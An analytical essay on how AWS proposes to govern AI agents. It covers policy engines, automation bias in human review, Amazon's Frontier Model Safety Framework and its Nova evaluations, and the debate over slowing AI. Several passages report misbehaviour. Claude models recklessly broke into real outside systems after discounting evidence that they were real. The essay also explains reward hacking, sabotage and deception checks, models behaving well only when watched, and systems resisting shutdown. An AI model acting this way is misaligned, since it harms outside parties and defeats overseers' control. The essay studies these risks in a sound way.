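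Automated reasoning would be a good way to find such a mistake, but AWS's analysis tools for Cedar do not work on Dogwood's history-based conditions. So when Dogwood was released, AWS could not formally analyse the rules that are easiest to get wrong. AWS has since released a preview of Greenlight, a service that looks for gaps and conflicts in agents' rules (Millward, 2026, *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*).

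The retailer's rules don't establish whether a customer deserves the money. Checking all 1,000 refunds a day at 30 seconds each would take one person eight hours and 20 minutes without a break, and 30 seconds is hardly enough to open the order and read the complaint. If only 50 of the refunds exceed €100, a reviewer who checks just those can spend more than nine minutes on each. Good limits therefore make careful review possible, but they leave the other 950 refunds unchecked unless someone samples them.

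Garman, the head of AWS, made a related argument at re:Invent in December 2026. According to Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*, he said that a 0.1% error rate over 1,000 steps leaves about a 35% chance of success. The result is closer to 37% (0.999 to the power of 1,000), and it assumes that errors are independent and that any one of them makes the whole job fail.

Garman was introducing Greenlight, a service that blocks tool calls that break a company's rules (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*). Such a service doesn't catch errors that break no rule, such as an €80 refund to the wrong customer.

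### Do reviewers notice?

Even a reviewer with enough time may miss the mistake. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists chose the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right about 45% of the time and inexperienced ones about 20%. Even the very experienced radiologists were influenced far too much by the suggestions to serve as an independent check.

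Perry, Srivastava and colleagues found something similar for code in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023). People with an AI assistant wrote less secure programs than people without one, and were more likely to believe their programs were secure. The assistant was an early model and current ones write much better code, but the overconfidence is harder to dismiss and may well grow as the tools improve.

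Review can still be useful despite these results. AI support helped radiologists in the Swedish breast-screening trial, but they were specialists whose job was to look for disease. A clerk who approves refunds all day has a duller task and less training for it. The retailer could at least check whether the review is working by adding known errors to the queue and measuring how many the clerk catches.

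### Answering for an agent and controlling it

Vogels says that a builder who answers for an agent must be able to control it, which is a sensible demand. Being accountable gives builders a reason to acquire that ability and makes clear whom others can sue, but it does not provide the ability itself.

His remark about will has a similar limit. Because software has no will, a company cannot blame it as if it were a disobedient employee. But people may still be unable to predict or stop what an agent does, just as they may be unable to predict or stop a landslide. An agent can cause harm simply by pursuing the goal someone gave it in a way that nobody thought to prevent.

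It is also unclear who the builder is. The retailer may have written the refund rule, but another company trained the model and AWS runs the policy engine. Vogels's principle puts most of the burden on the retailer, which suits AWS because it sells the other components. This is partly fair because the retailer chose the limits, but the retailer probably cannot inspect the model or find out why it approved a particular refund.

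Developers can be accountable for AI models they do not fully control, as Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, the company examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but it judged the behaviour misaligned (contrary to what its developers intended) because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

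There was no doubt about who had built the models, and Anthropic took responsibility for explaining what happened. None of that stopped the break-ins.

Vogels could reasonably reply that these incidents happened because boundaries failed. Models in a properly sealed sandbox could not have reached anyone's systems, whatever they believed about their surroundings. He would be right about the immediate cause, and the incidents support his insistence on limits outside the model.

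The reply is less reassuring about the next boundary, because even Anthropic's specialists got one wrong. Vogels told 钛媒体 that customers need only describe what an agent may do, and the agent will be unable to do anything else. This holds for actions that pass through the policy engine. According to AWS's documentation, history-based rules do not control requests between certain components in different accounts or regions, and customers have to add their own code where a request passes through other infrastructure.

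When a boundary fails, the damage depends on how the model behaves. The same configuration mistake would have done little harm if the model had recognised that the systems were real and stopped. A well-behaved refund agent would not pay the same suspicious claim fifty times just because the rules permit it. Vogels says much less about the model's behaviour as a safeguard, which matters most to researchers who worry about losing control of AI altogether.

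### Software that attacks itself

Vogels predicts that in 2027 companies will use agents against their own software. In his essay, he cites WannaCry, malware that spread around the world in 2017 using an exploit stolen from the US National Security Agency, even though a patch had been available for 59 days. Vogels argues that such attacks once took rare expertise and weeks of work, which forced attackers to choose their targets and gave defenders time. Agents now supply the expertise, and an attacker can cheaply run hundreds of them at once.

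Vogels therefore expects an organisation's own agents to attack its software hundreds or thousands of times before release, and to keep attacking it for as long as it runs. Amazon points to AWS Continuum as an early version of this. It looks for weaknesses in customers' code and proves which ones an attacker could exploit.

The prediction is plausible, partly because this work avoids much of the trouble with human review. An agent that reports a flaw can demonstrate it by carrying out the attack, so nobody has to judge whether the report merely sounds convincing. Repairs are harder to verify, since a patch that closes one hole can break something customers rely on. Vellante says the value of such systems depends on proven findings, safe and accurate repairs, and recovery.

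The agents would also be doing what Claude was doing when it broke into outside systems. A company that attacks its own software all year needs to keep those attacks within bounds the whole time, including where its systems connect to a bank's or a supplier's. Deciding what the agents may attack and getting permission from the owners of connected systems both seem like jobs for people.

Amazon expects the agents to free security experts for work that needs human judgement. For example, someone has to decide whether a hospital should take its booking system offline on a Monday morning to install a repair, or whether it should keep using an old scanner that no longer receives patches. Both decisions require a judgement about which harm to accept, even after a test attack has shown that a system is vulnerable.

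The need for speed will make it hard to involve people in all of these decisions. If attackers can exploit a flaw within minutes, a manager who takes an hour to approve the repair leaves the system exposed. Companies will probably make more of the choices in advance, for instance by letting an agent cause up to ten minutes of downtime without asking. As with the retailer's €100 limit, someone will have to watch for agents that repeatedly cause outages just short enough to be allowed.

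## Amazon's safety policy and the warnings of catastrophe

Companies can usually repair the damage from a wrong refund or an unnecessary outage. Some AI researchers and executives also warn of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. One route to it is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

A limited search found no statement by Vogels about extinction, superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) or slowing AI development. This is weak evidence of what he believes, because he may have discussed these subjects in one of his many long interviews, and interviewers tend to ask him about other things. In November 2026 Vellante pressed him on two related questions, whether current AI really learns from experience and how companies can safely test software that defends itself, but neither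 was about these subjects.

One piece of Vogels's advice does bear on how powerful AI should be. 钛媒体 summarises him as telling companies to control costs and that they need not chase the strongest model. A customer who follows this advice gives its agents less capacity to do damage. But the advice is about what customers should buy, and AI labs can keep building stronger models whatever any one customer chooses.

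### Amazon's thresholds

AWS divides responsible AI into eight dimensions: fairness, explainability, privacy and security, safety, controllability, veracity and robustness, governance, and transparency. Most concern the everyday quality of a product, such as whether a loan model treats similar applicants alike. Controllability, the ability to monitor and steer a system, is the closest to what Vogels asks of people who build agents.

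Amazon has a separate policy for severe risks, the Frontier Model Safety Framework, which it published around the time of the 2025 Paris AI summit. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates such models, gave Amazon feedback on the framework, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it among twelve such policies. Amazon promises to revisit the framework at least once a year, so a newer version may exist.

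The 2025 version sets three thresholds. A model crosses the first if its expert-level, interactive help would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It crosses the second if it would enable a moderately skilled hacker to find new, valuable vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. It crosses the third if it can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks.

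For weapons and hacking, only "material uplift" counts, meaning help beyond what public research and existing tools provide. Researchers can measure uplift by giving two groups the same task and letting only one group use the model. If 20 of 100 people succeed with an internet search and 26 of 100 succeed with the model, the uplift is six percentage points. The framework does not specify how many points would be material.

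Amazon's evaluators first measure a model's maximum capabilities, then test whether its safeguards hold. If the model reaches a threshold, they report this to the senior vice-president responsible for the model, the chief security officer and the lawyers. Senior leaders must approve the safeguards and decide whether to launch. Amazon says it will not deploy the model until the safeguards are adequate. Crossing a threshold therefore delays a release, perhaps for a long time, but does not necessarily cancel it.

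Amazon's framework concentrates on people misusing a model and has no separate threshold for loss of control. Its threshold for AI research comes closest, but it is very high because the model must replace human researchers. A model that did 90% of the research while people directed the rest would not meet it, even if research progressed several times faster. The framework's firm commitments also concern public deployment, but a model that automates AI research could do much of its work inside the company before release.

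### What the tests found

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes how Amazon applied these rules to its most capable model at the time. For the biological part, an outside firm, Nemesys Insights, chose 120 questions about synthetic biology, microbiology and ways of delivering pathogens. Three experts scored each response blind.

Nova Premier refused 17% of the questions and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the other 78 questions directly, including 44 that the experts had said it should definitely not answer. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model "routinely displayed" a capability that was necessary but not sufficient for crossing the biological threshold.

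Amazon judged the model safe to release. This is consistent with the framework, which requires adequate safeguards only after a model crosses a threshold. It is also somewhat alarming, because the model answered most of the questions it should have refused, yet apparently fell just below the threshold.

The hacking tests raise a different problem. The framework is meant to measure the model's maximum capability, but a test with content filters on measures the model and its safeguards together. In one exercise, Nova Premier planned an attack correctly, but the filters stopped it before it wrote the final code. Krishna and colleagues present such failures as signs of a safe design, and they may be, but someone who bypassed the filters might get considerably more out of the model.

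METR raised a similar concern in its review of the model's ability to do AI research. It read transcripts from six machine-learning tasks and found that every solution either didn't work or was much worse than the reference solution. It also checked simulated scenarios for early signs of sabotage, strategic deception or reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. METR found none, but recommended repeating some tests without the filters in case the filters had hidden something.

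Amazon's own simulations gave less clear-cut results. Several copies of Nova Premier worked together or competed in made-up research projects, and other models judged their behaviour. The judges flagged something for review in 56% of the scenarios, compared with 33% for the earlier Nova Pro. Amazon attributes the rise to Nova Premier's more complex behaviour and says that nothing crossed a threshold. That is fairly weak reassurance, because the thresholds measure dangerous abilities, while the judges were looking for actions such as circumventing safeguards.

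The newest evaluation found in a limited search is *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, January 2026). The table gives its scores for all three models, as the percentage of questions or challenges each got right.

| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology knowledge | 82 | 84 | 82 |
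| Hazardous chemistry knowledge | 63 | 66 | 71 |
| Correcting laboratory procedures | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 15 | 30 | 29 |
| Hacking challenges without guidance | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Hacking challenges with guidance | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |

Expert virologists average 22.1% on the virology test, even with internet access, so both newer models outscored the typical expert. Laboratory work demands much more than written answers, so a good score does not make anyone able to build a weapon. The hacking scores are low but rose quickly. Without guidance, Nova Premier solved one of 40 challenges and Nova 2.0 Lite solved four.

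Nemesys also ran a much larger study of Nova 2.0 Lite, with nearly 800 participants. The study found that the model was below the overall weapons threshold but gave a "meaningful" uplift in planning radiological attacks. Amazon responded with stronger filters and more monitoring. This is the framework at its best, because an outside test found a specific danger and Amazon acted on it even though the model was below the threshold. But the report does not give the size of the uplift, so outsiders cannot judge how close the model came to the threshold.

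The report's summary says that external reviewers agreed the model was safe for public release, but METR's printed statement covers only the threshold for AI research, and METR based it mainly on results Amazon supplied. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says that other leading companies' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions. Amazon's framework is clearer about who decides, though the decision-makers are its own executives, and the criticisms about thresholds and audits apply to it too.

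### Models that leave Amazon's control

In July 2026 Amazon announced that it was winding down most of its Nova models, including Nova Premier, to concentrate on one frontier model, according to *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026). On 1 December it introduced Ergo, a model whose weights anyone can download and run (Amazon, 2026). On Amazon's private set of software tasks, Ergo succeeded 65% of the time, more often than the previous generation of closed models but less often than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded 81%.

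Open weights make the framework harder to apply. Several of its safeguards, such as filtering a model's inputs and outputs, work only while Amazon runs the model. People who run Ergo on their own hardware can leave the filters out. The remedy Amazon chose for Nova 2.0 Lite could not protect them or the public. Careful selection of training data and resistance to malicious retraining would still help, but Amazon can't recall the weights if these measures prove inadequate. Testing before release therefore matters much more for Ergo than it did for Nova.

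The framework also covers only models that Amazon develops, which have not been the most powerful ones it sells. Peter DeSantis, Amazon's AI chief, said in June that its own models "haven't been at the frontier" (Stan, 2026, *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*). AWS also sells access to Anthropic's Claude, so another company's safety policy is the decisive one for some of the strongest models AWS customers use.

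### Amazon and the call to slow down

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks such policies are no longer enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI has advanced very fast since about the summer of 2026 and that labs must slow the growth of its capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up. He lists risks including loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption, and thinks commercial competition makes them worse.

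The idea already had support inside the labs. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to back international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that leaders of other large AI companies joined Amodei's call after his essay. Goertzel (2026), a veteran AI researcher who also expects human-level AI, scornfully called the appeal dubious in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* and rejected the view that building such systems would kill everyone.

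In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training. A lab would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

Amazon did not join the call. A spokesperson told Reuters, in *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026), that labs should release models only when they are safe and fully tested, and that there was no need to choose between progress and safety. This position treats each model separately. Amodei worries about the interval between models, because a lab could test every release properly and still have too little time to learn from one before the next arrives. The proposed wait would also apply to models that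 no customer can use yet, which a rule about releases does not cover.

Garman went further in November, saying that AI safety can't rely on an "emergency brake" and urging companies to be bold in deploying AI, according to Moore (2026), in *'Get the foundation right'*. He has a point about the brake, since stopping an agent does not recover money it has already sent or data it has already leaked. Limits built in from the start, as Vogels recommends, prevent more of this harm. But such limits can be faulty, so even a company that has built them well needs a way to stop an agent. Some of Amodei's proposals are also closer to ongoing limits than to an emergency stop.

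Amazon has financial interests on both sides of this argument. It had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by December 2025, according to Briefly's *AWS CEO Matt Garman Wants to Reassert Amazon's Cloud Dominance*. The two companies extended their partnership a year later to let customers run Claude in their own data centres on AWS equipment (Amazon, *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations*, 2026). A slowdown might reduce demand for Amazon's computing power and the value of its investment, but it would also give Amazon's weaker models time to catch up. These mixed interests are a poor guide to whether Amazon's argument is right.

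### From capability to catastrophe

The current debate grew out of a one-sentence statement from 2023 that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not explain how AI could cause extinction, so readers had little to dispute except its conclusion. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman signed it, as did Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, who later told Fortune (2026) that the probability was "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess. *Existential Risk?*, a letter published by the education company deeplearning.ai a week after the statement, called for a conversation about realistic risks instead.

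The fuller argument starts from the point that an AI system that can plan, write software and use other people's systems can do more harm than one that only answers questions. Vogels accepted this much in Shenzhen, where he said that a more capable agent could do more damage.

The next claim is that training does not reliably give a system the goals its developers intend, which is the problem of alignment. Developers reward behaviour they can observe, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. For example, a model rewarded whenever its code passes a set of tests may learn to write correct code, or it may learn to pass the tests by any available means. Its behaviour looks the same either way until it finds a flaw in a test. A system pursuing almost any goal also has some reason to avoid being switched off, because that would stop it from finishing its task.

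Vogels comes closest to disputing this step when he says that AI has no independent will, but the argument requires only a system that pursues a goal, as a chess program does. He does not otherwise address the problem of goals. Amazon's tests provide a little evidence, since METR found no deception in Nova Premier, but Nova Premier could not complete the research tasks, so it is a poor guide to how a much stronger model would behave.

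The next step in the argument is that oversight will fail as systems improve. People cannot check work they do not understand, and a system with the wrong goal might behave well only while someone is checking. This is the step Vogels answers best. Policy engines and mathematical proofs do not depend on the model's good behaviour, so researchers who fear catastrophe should welcome both.

Vogels's answer works best when people can list the permitted actions in advance, as they can for refunds. This is much harder for an agent that does open-ended research or writes the software that monitors other agents, because useful and dangerous actions can look alike. The people with the most to gain from such agents will also be under pressure to widen the agents' permissions.

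The last step is that the harm could be irreversible, for example if a system had copied itself widely or helped someone release a dangerous pathogen. Vogels's insistence on responsibility helps little here, because courts, regulators and customers must still be able to hold the builder to account afterwards. His demand for human review before an agent acts, wherever lives are at stake, is more useful, but it depends on the reviewer recognising the dangerous action, which the previous step gives reason to doubt.

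The conclusion depends on every step, and each could be wrong. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio combines the steps by multiplying the probabilities that AI becomes dangerously capable, that at least one of two routes then leads towards catastrophe, and that existing defences fail. One route is that the AI develops harmful goals of its own.

Suppose the first probability is 50%, the two routes have probabilities of 10% and 20%, and defences fail 20% of the time. The chance of at least one route is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28%, and the overall risk is 0.5 × 0.28 × 0.2, or 2.8%. If defences fail half the time, the overall risk rises to 7%. These inputs are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But even a 2.8% chance of killing everyone would be intolerable, so a sceptic has to argue that at least one of these probabilities is tiny.

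### Resilience instead of a slowdown

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, sets out the most developed alternative to pacing, which focuses on defences. They agree that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations, which change slowly, will set the pace of its effects. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence.

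Their remedy is to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. In Bengio's terms, this lowers the probability that defences fail. A hospital that can run on paper for a week survives a cyberattack whether it comes from a criminal, a government or a runaway AI agent. Such preparations are useful even if every prediction about superintelligence is wrong, a considerable advantage over measures that help only if the pessimists are right.

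The argument that institutions adopt AI slowly is less reassuring about attacks than about ordinary use. A hospital may need years to adopt an AI system for diagnosis, but a hacker can use a new model the day it comes out. Vogels makes nearly the same point when he predicts that companies will have to attack their own software continuously. Resilience also helps little if the harm leaves no functioning institutions to recover from it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan disagree with the people who want to slow down mainly about whether AI could cause such harm.

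The camps agree on much about nearer dangers. Amodei lists cyberattacks and biological weapons among his main concerns, and Amazon's framework has thresholds for both. Vogels wants strict limits on what agents may do, which would also make a badly aligned agent less dangerous. They can all support requiring outside tests of a powerful model or fixing a hospital's old software without first settling the odds of extinction. They disagree about what to do when a model passes today's tests and its developer wants to use it to build a much stronger one. Amodei would make the developer wait, while Amazon's published rules would let it start immediately.
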